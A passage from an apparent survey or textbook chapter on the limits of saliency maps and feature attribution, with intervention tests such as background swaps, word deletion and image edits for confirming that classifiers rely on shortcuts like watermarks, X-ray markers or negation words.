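The user sees the attributions and applies some rule, such as choosing H₁ whenever the watermark's attribution is above 0.5. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of choosing H₁ when H₁ is true, and its specificity is its probability of choosing H₀ when H₀ is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the map and chooses H₁ with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a better total:

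sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The flat and rising models show why. They have the same attribution, so any rule must choose H₁ with the same probability for both, say q. H₁ is true of the rising model, so the sensitivity is at most q. H₀ is true of the flat model, so the specificity is at most 1 − q. Seeing the prediction as well wouldn't help, because both models output 1.

The problem remains when a model has more features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, combine completeness with another common requirement, that a feature the model never uses scores zero. If a model uses only feature j, then feature j must receive f(xⱼ) − f(bⱼ). With linearity, the same holds for each term in a model that sums separate functions of its features. Any of the four watermark models could therefore be one term in a model with thousands of inputs, and the watermark's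 attribution would be the same.

The theorem assumes that the possible models are varied enough to include functions that behave differently near the example but have the same attribution, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the baseline is some distance from the example. If the baseline were a watermark of size 0.95, the attributions of the flat, rising, falling and steep models would be 0, 0.10, −0.09 and 0.19, and the user could tell them apart.

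A corollary applies the result to spurious features. A user who wants to know whether a model's output responds to the background, for inputs close to a particular example, can't conclude that it does from a high score for the background, or that it doesn't from a low one. A non-zero score from Integrated Gradients still shows that the model uses the feature somewhere between the baseline and the input. The flat model, for example, does use the watermark, but only when the watermark is less than half its usual size.

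The proof concerns the worst case. It shows that misleading pairs of models exist, but it doesn't show that training often produces them. Experiments are needed to find out how often a map misleads people about real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question precisely and then evaluate the model repeatedly, which they say can outperform many more complex attribution methods. In the watermark example, users would run the model with several watermark sizes close to 1.

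### What the theorem leaves standing

A plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The slopes in the table are the gradients at 1. For all four models, they correctly describe the effect of a very small change, but they can be wrong about larger changes. Like Sundararajan and colleagues' single-input network, the flat model has a slope of 0 for an input it uses, in this case the watermark.

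Inferring behaviour from saliency is also safe for linear models. Their slope is the same everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature its weight times its distance from the baseline. A user who knows that distance can divide by it to recover the weight, unless the distance is zero.

Many nonlinear models are still fairly smooth. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that, for a smooth model, any complete and linear method that gives unused features a score of zero produces the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method's scores also change only gradually as the model changes, the remainder is at most a constant times the model's greatest curvature. With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution and the slope at 1 can differ by at most half the greatest curvature. If a user knew the curvature never exceeded 1, an attribution of 1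 would guarantee a slope between 0.5 and 1.5. The rising, falling and steep models have curvatures of 2, 6 and 8, which is why their attributions can be so far from their slopes.

This guarantee is useful for a model with a few well-behaved inputs. It is weaker for photographs because the bound on the remainder grows with the number of features. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 features, so the bound could be too loose to use unless the network is almost linear.

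Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the usual requirements are too restrictive and propose keeping only linearity. They define scores for simple functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build the scores of complicated models from these. In one version, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. This may be a better definition for some purposes, but it doesn't solve the watermark problem. With only one feature, there are no others to average over, so the score is f(1), which is again 1 for the flat, rising and falling models and 0 for the steep one.

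### How much an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what a user already knows. The user begins with a set of functions that the model might be, and the model's prediction for one input rules out those that would have predicted something else. The explanation then rules out more. Günther and colleagues call it informative if the remaining set is less complex than before, as measured by Rademacher complexity:

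Rₙ(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here the xᵢ are n random inputs, and each σᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1. The formula measures how well, on average, the best function in the set F can fit random labels. If an explanation leaves this number unchanged, the remaining functions can fit random labels at other inputs as well as before.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, because a function's slope at the example can change without affecting the function outside a tiny region around it. They are also uninformative if the model must stay within a small distance of a straight line, because tiny, steep wiggles can still produce any slope. Limiting the size of the gradients is not enough to make them informative, but limiting both their size and how fast they change is.

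Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. This holds even though SHAP seems less vulnerable because it takes account of the model's behaviour far from the example. An example's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the example. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of other inputs without changing the scores. SHAP is informative when tree depth has a fixed limit.

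These results are consistent with a gradient being accurate for very small changes. The gradient describes the model at the example, but without limits on curvature it doesn't help to predict the output for any other input. A user who looks for patterns in explanations usually wants to predict what the model will do with other images, so the stricter standard applies here.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers make an explanation informative by adding a guaranteed limit on how fast it can change within a stated distance of the example. With this guarantee, gradients are informative for any differentiable function whose gradients have a limited size. The proofs cover tabular data, and images are left to future work. Günther and colleagues also note that robust networks tend to have more readable gradients than ordinary ones, which fits the theory. This gives some support to studies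 that search for spurious features in a robust network, but the results still have to be checked on the ordinary networks people use.

Correlated features cause a different problem. An appendix to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring features separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results, which is a little unfair, since they do recommend repeated evaluation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when two correlated features have equal effects, every model that ranks one above the other has an equally accurate counterpart with the reverse ranking. In its simulations, the order flipped about half the time. If a watermark and a horse are correlated in this way, a map may rank the watermark higher only because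 of chance in one training run.

### Suppressor variables

A model can also have a good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two features:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal is either 1 or −1, and it is also the label. The best model is x₁ − x₂, because subtracting the noise leaves the signal. If the signal is −1 and the noise is 3, then x₁ is 2, which on its own would suggest a label of 1. Subtracting x₂ gives the correct label, −1. But x₂ alone gives no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it helps a model remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

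Saliency methods give the suppressor, x₂, a substantial score. The gradients for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important apart from the sign. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −3 in this example. The suppressor's score is larger in magnitude, although only x₁ contains the signal.

In a more general version, the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If the correlation is c and the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on x₁. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is still slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's.

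Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally depends on age, so a model may use age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual. An expert who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might see a high score for age and reject a good model. Similarly, someone auditing a hiring model for discrimination can't tell from a high score for gender whether the model uses gender to predict performance or to remove gender's influence from another feature.

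Deleting a feature and measuring the loss of accuracy, a common check on saliency maps, doesn't help here. Removing x₂ from the model x₁ − x₂ brings all the noise back, so accuracy falls and the high score for x₂ appears justified. A map that marks x₂ is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because the output does depend on x₂. Wilming and colleagues count the high score as an error because they require an important feature to have a statistical association with the label. It would be a mistake to conclude from the map that x₂ predicts the label.

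Wilming and colleagues show that an older method called Pattern, which measures how each feature varies with the model's output, gives the suppressor a score of zero. The output of x₁ − x₂ is the signal, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂. This is useful to know, but it would be a poor way to find out which features a model relies on. In the horse photographs, the source tag was more common when there was a horse, so the output of any good horse classifier would vary with the tag. That includes the neural network, whose prediction barely changed when the researchers removed the tag. A method like Pattern could flag the tag for both classifiers, although only one of them relied on it.

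Nobody knows how often suppressors affect explanations in practice. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors occur widely in real data, and suggest lighting and weather as possible examples in photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that various explanation methods failed to dismiss suppressors in simulations, but says the effect on real applications is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

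A suppressor also stops being harmless if its relation to the noise changes. Suppose x₂ comes from a sensor, and a hospital replaces it with one whose noise is equally large but unrelated to the noise in x₁. The model x₁ − x₂ would then add a second source of noise instead of removing the first, and do worse than x₁ alone. Under Tanaka and colleagues' definition, x₂ would now be a spurious feature, because it added information about the label in training but not in deployment.

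### Errors in both directions

Using these results, one can construct a model whose saliency map matches human annotations even though its score also depends on an irrelevant feature. Suppose the score is o + 4w² − 4w, where o measures how clearly a horse is visible and w is the size of a watermark. Both are 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the horse an attribution of 1 and the watermark an attribution of 0, so the map agrees perfectly with an outline of the horse. But halving the size of the watermark would reduce the model's score from 1 to 0, even with the horse fully visible.

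A sound model can also fail the comparison. Suppose a classifier recognises a malignant lesion by how dark it is. The lesion's brightness depends on both its pigment and the lighting, so the classifier corrects for the lighting by subtracting the brightness of the surrounding skin. An annotator would outline only the lesion. If the saliency map marked the whole lesion and an equal area of skin, ground truth coverage would be 1, but saliency coverage and IoU would both be 0.5. Shared Interest might place the image among the context-dependent cases, where a reviewer could mistake the correction for a shortcut. The false alarms in the planted-shortcut experiments had a different cause, since those maps marked signals that the normal models hardly relied on.

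Editing the photographs would expose the dependence on the watermark, but the lesion classifier needs a more careful test. Brightening only the skin would change the classifier's output, just as it would if the classifier were using a shortcut. Brightening the whole photograph would keep the difference between the lesion and the skin the same.

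## Changing the input or the setting and watching the prediction

A saliency map can't show whether a lesion classifier is correcting for lighting or taking a shortcut, but a suitable edit to the input can. An intervention test changes the suspected feature, leaves the rest of the input alone and measures the change in the prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran such a test by moving the source tag from an image of a horse to one of a sports car.

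Suppose an analyst has seen 40 saliency maps that mark a ruler next to a benign mole. She suspects that the model treats rulers as a sign that a mole is benign. If so, adding a ruler to photographs of malignant moles should make the model classify more of them as benign. If it doesn't, she has to revise the idea or give it up. The test also avoids the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for saliency maps, because she directly measures the effect of the change she wants to know about.

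The main risk is that an edited input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, which is why Singla and Feizi used noise instead of black patches. The usual safeguard is a control edit that disturbs the input about as much but leaves the suspected feature unchanged. For example, an analyst who covers a ruler with a black rectangle can also cover plain skin with one of the same size. The difference between the two resulting changes in the prediction estimates the ruler's effect better than either change alone.

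### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a control of this kind into ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They used software to cut out the object in each of 4,050 test photographs, then pasted it onto a different background. In one version of the test set, the background came from another photograph of the same class. In another version, it came from a photograph of a random class. Pasting leaves similar cut edges and odd lighting in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them, which Xiao and colleagues call the background gap, estimates how much the model relies on the background to identify the class.

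The table shows results for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine broad ones.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
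| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Without the control, someone would compare 96.2% with 76.3% and blame the background for the 20-point loss. With it, they would attribute only 6 of those points to the background's class. The true effect of the background may be between 6 and 20 points, because the classes are broad. A duck pasted into a forest counts as having a bird's background, so some of the loss attributed to pasting may come from an unsuitable background.

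The two copies were almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but one relied on backgrounds much more than the other. The copy trained on the nine classes could often correctly name an object that wasn't in the image, whereas guessing would be right 11% of the time. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training images explained the difference and found no evidence for either.

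Two of their more striking figures need careful interpretation. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a model predict the background's class. This is a worst case from a search over many backgrounds, and most backgrounds mislead the model far less often. They also report that about 35% of images require the background for a correct prediction. They counted an image if the model recognised the original but not the same object pasted onto a random background, so the group must include some images where the pasting itself caused the mistake.

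They then trained a model on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background could no longer predict the object. This model was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on ordinary photographs, though less accurate on the original photographs. In the two examples they show, its saliency maps also marked more of the object. Some of the gain may come from practice with pasted objects, but the model's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five kinds of background, as one would expect if it mostly ignores them. Dembinsky and colleagues found much smaller gains when they trained models to have better maps.

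Backgrounds can also vary in how unusual they are for an object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested this with 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object, and objects from 918 ImageNet classes. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and they measured how close two classes were by how similar their lists were, averaging over ten classifiers. They then pasted objects into the backgrounds, choosing classes increasingly far from that of the removed object.

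All 35 models the researchers tested became less accurate with distance, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant pairings. Every image in this comparison contains a pasted object, so pasting alone can't explain the decline. The decline remained in every model after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for how sharply its edge stood out. The dependence on backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues found in 2020 therefore persists in a much wider range of networks, including vision transformers.

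Although accuracy fell with distance on average, it rose for a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than nature scenes. The curves also had a different shape when the researchers defined distance using WordNet, a dictionary of word relations. The test therefore shows that models struggle with pairings that are distant on a classifier-based measure, which may not be the pairings that look strangest to a person.

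Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one vision transformer to see which class each patch of the image indicated. In some of the model's mistakes, many patches indicated the correct class. A simple rule that took these patches into account raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although they measured this on the same images they had used to develop the rule. Finding good evidence for an object inside a network therefore doesn't show that the prediction depends on it.

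### Deleting words

For text, the simplest edit is to delete the words that a saliency map marks. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set this test beside agreement with people. Their benchmark combines seven collections of text, including film reviews and questions about Wikipedia passages, in which people marked the words or sentences that justify each label. It has two deletion measures:

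comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the text, r is the set of words the map marks, and m is the probability the model gives to its original prediction. High comprehensiveness means the model was less confident without the marked words. Despite the name, low sufficiency is better, because it means the marked words were enough on their own.

A model classifies the sentence "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" as negative with a probability of 0.95. A person marks "cold" and "rude". Suppose reviewers in the training data mentioned waiters mainly to complain about them, and the model learned to rely on that. Two maps might then score as follows.

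| Marked words | IoU with the person's words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cold", "rude" | 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| "waiter" | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The map that agrees perfectly with the person is worse on both deletion measures, because the model relies mainly on "waiter".

Most maps score every word, so DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They measured agreement between a map and the words people marked using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when those words are near the top of the map's ranking. The table shows three of the collections. Within each collection, all the maps explain the same model, a network built on BERT.

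| Collection | Measure | Attention weights | Gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Agreement | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews | Sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Commonsense questions | Agreement | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| Commonsense questions | Comprehensiveness | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
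| Commonsense questions | Sufficiency | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs | Agreement | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |
| Sentence pairs | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| Sentence pairs | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

For film reviews, attention weights agreed best with people and LIME agreed worst, but LIME had the highest comprehensiveness (the drop in the model's confidence when a method's top words are deleted) and attention had the lowest. For the commonsense questions, LIME's scores agreed with people less than random scores did, but their comprehensiveness was about three times as high. For the sentence pairs, LIME did best on every measure. Choosing a saliency method by its agreement with people would have meant picking the one with the highest comprehensiveness for the sentence pairs, but the one with the lowest for the film reviews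 and commonsense questions.

LIME has an advantage in this test because it is based on deleting words. A faithful map can also score too low on comprehensiveness when a text contains several interchangeable cues. If either "cold" or "rude" is enough for a model to predict a negative review, deleting only "cold" will change little, even though the model used it.

Deleting words can also create inputs unfamiliar to the model. In *SCENE*, Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024) give the example of "I love this movie". Without "love", the sentence is incomplete and has no sentiment, so the model's response may reveal little about how it treats normal sentences. They also cite earlier work in which networks stayed highly confident about shortened texts that made no sense to people. Unfamiliar inputs are a particular concern for sufficiency, which depends on the model's response to a few leftover words.

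They instead have another language model fill the gap with likely words, and average the change in the prediction over several versions. The results read more like ordinary text, but the new words also affect the prediction. Replacing "love" with "hate" may change the prediction because of the word "hate", while replacing it with "adore" may hardly change the prediction even though the model was using "love". A substitution test is therefore most informative when the experimenter decides what has to stay the same.

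### From a surface cue to a confirmed shortcut

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a procedure that proposes possible shortcuts in a text dataset, checks whether they predict the label, and then tests whether a particular model depends on them. Its main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model has to say whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Earlier research had shown that models often predict entailment when the sentences share many words and contradiction when the second contains a negation.

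The procedure starts by giving a language model batches of training examples without their labels. The language model proposes surface cues and writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One cue might be that the second sentence contains "never", "no" or "not". Because each cue is code, a computer can check it on the whole training set. For MNLI, the language model proposed 625 cues, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

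For each cue and label, the software then calculates an odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the cue is present. It keeps pairs with a clear association in one part of the data, corrects for the large number of tests, and requires the association to appear again in a separate part. It can also discard cues that appear so often with a label that they may define it. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten best.

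An association in the data doesn't show that a model uses it, so the third step looks at the model's predictions. The useful examples are those in which the cue is present but the label contradicts it. Suppose 200 sentence pairs contain a negation but aren't contradictions, and the model calls 60 of them contradictions. Of 1,000 pairs without a negation, it calls 120 contradictions. The rates are 30% and 12%, and the overall rate is 180/1,200, or 15%, so

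z = (0.30 − 0.12) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 6.5

A z above about 1.6 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, so this cue would pass easily.

All ten cues passed this screening for both of the models that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, BERT and RoBERTa, and the same happened in a second task, possibly because the screen requires a statistically significant difference but not a large one. With 20,000 examples in one group and 100,000 in the other, error rates of 13% and 12% would give a z of about 3.9. The screen also can't separate the effect of a cue from that of other features that tend to accompany it. Sentences with negations may be harder for other reasons, which would raise the error rate even in a model that didn't use the negation.

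The last step removes the cue while trying to keep the label the same. Suppose the first sentence is "The museum is open every day" and the second is "The museum is never open on Mondays". An edit could change the second to "The museum is closed on Mondays", which still contradicts the first but has no negation word. GPT-4o writes the edit, the code for the cue checks that it is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the relation between the sentences is unchanged. If it has changed, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The procedure counts a cue as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

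| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop after the edit | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
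| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs. The confirmed cues include the two shortcuts known from earlier research. Both models had learned from the same sentence pairs but differed in the cues they used, so the data alone isn't enough to tell which cues a model uses.

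Ravuru and Srivastava say the last cue in the table shows that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model uses the cue, which is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. The average drop of 7.4 points was well above the 3-point minimum and close to the drop for negation, so the cue presumably failed because the drop wasn't statistically significant. Only 1% of contradictions contain the cue, which leaves few sentences to test, so "not confirmed" is a fairer description than "not used".

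They also ran the procedure on film reviews, where words such as "superb" and "terrible" strongly predicted the label. None of the 13 cues they could test passed the last step, and the average change in probability was less than one point. They conclude that the models had not learned to use these words as a superficial shortcut. However, the edits kept each review's sentiment, so a model could rely heavily on such words and still do well when one replaced another with the same meaning. The test distinguishes whether a model depends on particular words or on what they mean, which is what one wants to know about "never" in a sentence pair.

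In the second task, detecting toxic online comments, all ten cues passed for both models. Seven were about race, religion, sexual orientation or related social issues, and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by more than 40 points. That is alarming, because mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" caused the largest drop, 67 points, but an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. Interventions can show that a model depends on a cue, but people still have to decide whether that dependence is appropriate.

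These large drops should also be read with caution. When a comment contained several cues, the edit removed them together, so the drop measured for each cue included the effects of the others. An edit may also have made a comment milder. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the original label. Under a stricter test that removed one cue at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed cues to retrain the models. On HANS, a test for catching models that rely on word overlap, the best method for MNLI raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%. This supports the results of the edits, because the HANS sentences come from a different source.

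The procedure can find only cues that can be written as rules about the text, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or style. The full procedure also needs a model to test, but Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first two steps on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. They found that length and formatting often predicted which answer people preferred. These results describe the preference data, and a model trained on such data may not have learned to use the same cues.

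### COVID-19 detectors and the marks on an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data had made the task too easy. The data typically combined one collection containing only COVID-19 cases with another containing none, so a network could label every image correctly by recognising which collection it came from.

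They reproduced this situation with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. They also made a second dataset, which they expected to be safer because all its images came from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on held-out images from that dataset and on images from the other one.

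These tests used the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen COVID-19 image than to a randomly chosen image without COVID-19. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues reported that the AUC fell from 0.992 on held-out images to 0.76 on outside images in one direction, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The networks therefore lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. The Spanish dataset was no more reliable, possibly because its two halves still came from different collections, recorded at different times and partly at different hospitals.

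The researchers tested two other possible causes of the drop. One was the models' complexity, but simpler models did not generalise better. The other was that the COVID-19 images from publications might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

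To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right. These letters looked different in the two collections.

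The researchers then trained generative networks to turn an X-ray without COVID-19 into one that looked as if it came from the COVID-19 collection, and the reverse. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but the letters and the edges of the image often changed too. This method can reveal differences that no saliency map marks, but it doesn't isolate any of them, because a generated image changes many things at once.

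Finally, the researchers edited the images by hand. In one example, they swapped the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's output for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01 on the log-odds scale, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50%. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the output by about 6.5, which was also more than almost all the random patches did. The network still predicted no COVID-19, so the shoulders were only one of several cues.

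The combined evidence is much stronger than any one part of it. The outside data showed that something was wrong but not what. The maps and generated images suggested the letters and the shoulders as possible causes, and the edits confirmed that both affected the predictions. But the published edits cover only a few images, so they can't show what share of the networks' mistakes each cue caused.

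The score on outside data also doesn't measure how much real disease a network detects. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that COVID-19 patients were positioned differently from other patients in both. Part of the AUC of 0.76 could therefore still come from shortcuts. Data from elsewhere exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut's correlation with the label is weaker or absent there. A cue that predicted the disease at every hospital wouldn't be spurious by Tanaka and colleagues' definition, but doctors would still want to know if a diagnosis depended on a patient's position.

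After the study appeared in a journal, the researchers' own school, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), reported that at least one of the criticised models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals. Nobody knew whether doctors used it for patients or only for research, and DeGrave thought that such models were rarely or never used clinically. Janizek said that an AI system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images."

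### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

A saliency map that marks a letter outside the lungs obviously departs from a radiologist's outline, but smaller mismatches are harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared saliency maps of chest X-rays with a human benchmark. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that they tested seven saliency methods on ten common conditions, and that all the methods did worse than the radiologists. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for conditions that were small or had complicated shapes.

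That pattern suggests that the maps are part of the problem. If a heatmap has 14 by 14 cells and the X-ray is 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 2.5 centimetres wide. Such a map can't follow the outline of a one-centimetre nodule, even if the network used only the nodule. But Grad-CAM also located conditions better when the network was more confident, so the network may be part of the problem too. Or both the network and the map may do better on large, obvious conditions. Comparing confident and unconfident predictions for conditions of similar size would help separate these explanations.

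Clinicians can also judge heatmaps without drawing outlines. For *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps of correct predictions. They found complete or partial focus on the lungs and chest in 93% and visible attention to artefacts in 9%. The 93% is only partly reassuring, because a heatmap with partial focus on the lungs may also mark something else. The nine heatmaps with artefacts are more useful to a developer, who could remove the artefacts from those X-rays and run the network again to see whether the correct predictions depended on them. Heatmaps of wrong predictions might reveal more, though.

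### Putting the studies in order

These methods work best in an order where each narrows the search for the next. The melanoma model that Boggust and colleagues showed to a dermatologist is a good example, because its maps marked artefacts next to benign lesions and nobody had yet edited the photographs. An analyst could continue as follows.

1. Sort the saliency maps by their overlap with the lesions' outlines, or cluster them if there are no outlines. Look for groups that contain a much larger share of one class's images than of the other's.
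2. Turn the suspicion into a prediction before editing anything. Here it would be that adding the artefact to a malignant lesion makes the model call it benign more often than adding a patch of plain skin does.
3. Make both edits on the same photographs and count the changed predictions. Then remove the artefact from benign lesions to see whether the effect also works in the other direction.
4. Test the model on photographs from another clinic, preferably one where the artefact appears next to malignant lesions too. Compare its accuracy on malignant lesions with and without the artefact.

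Suppose the model initially classifies 200 malignant lesions correctly. Pasting in the artefact changes 60 of those predictions to benign, and pasting in plain skin changes 10. After subtracting the effect of pasting itself, the artefact accounts for a change in about 25% of the predictions.

The analyst could easily miss this in the other clinic's overall accuracy. If only one in 100 malignant lesions there has the artefact, a drop of 25 percentage points for those lesions would lower the accuracy on all malignant lesions by 0.25 points. The last step therefore compares the two groups separately, and the analyst may have to look for more photographs with the artefact.

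The last two steps can also give conflicting results. If the edits have no effect but the model does badly at the other clinic, the artefact is probably not the main cause of the mistakes. The clinic may use a different camera or see different patients, or the model may rely on another shortcut. The analyst can then sort or cluster the maps of the new mistakes and form another hypothesis.
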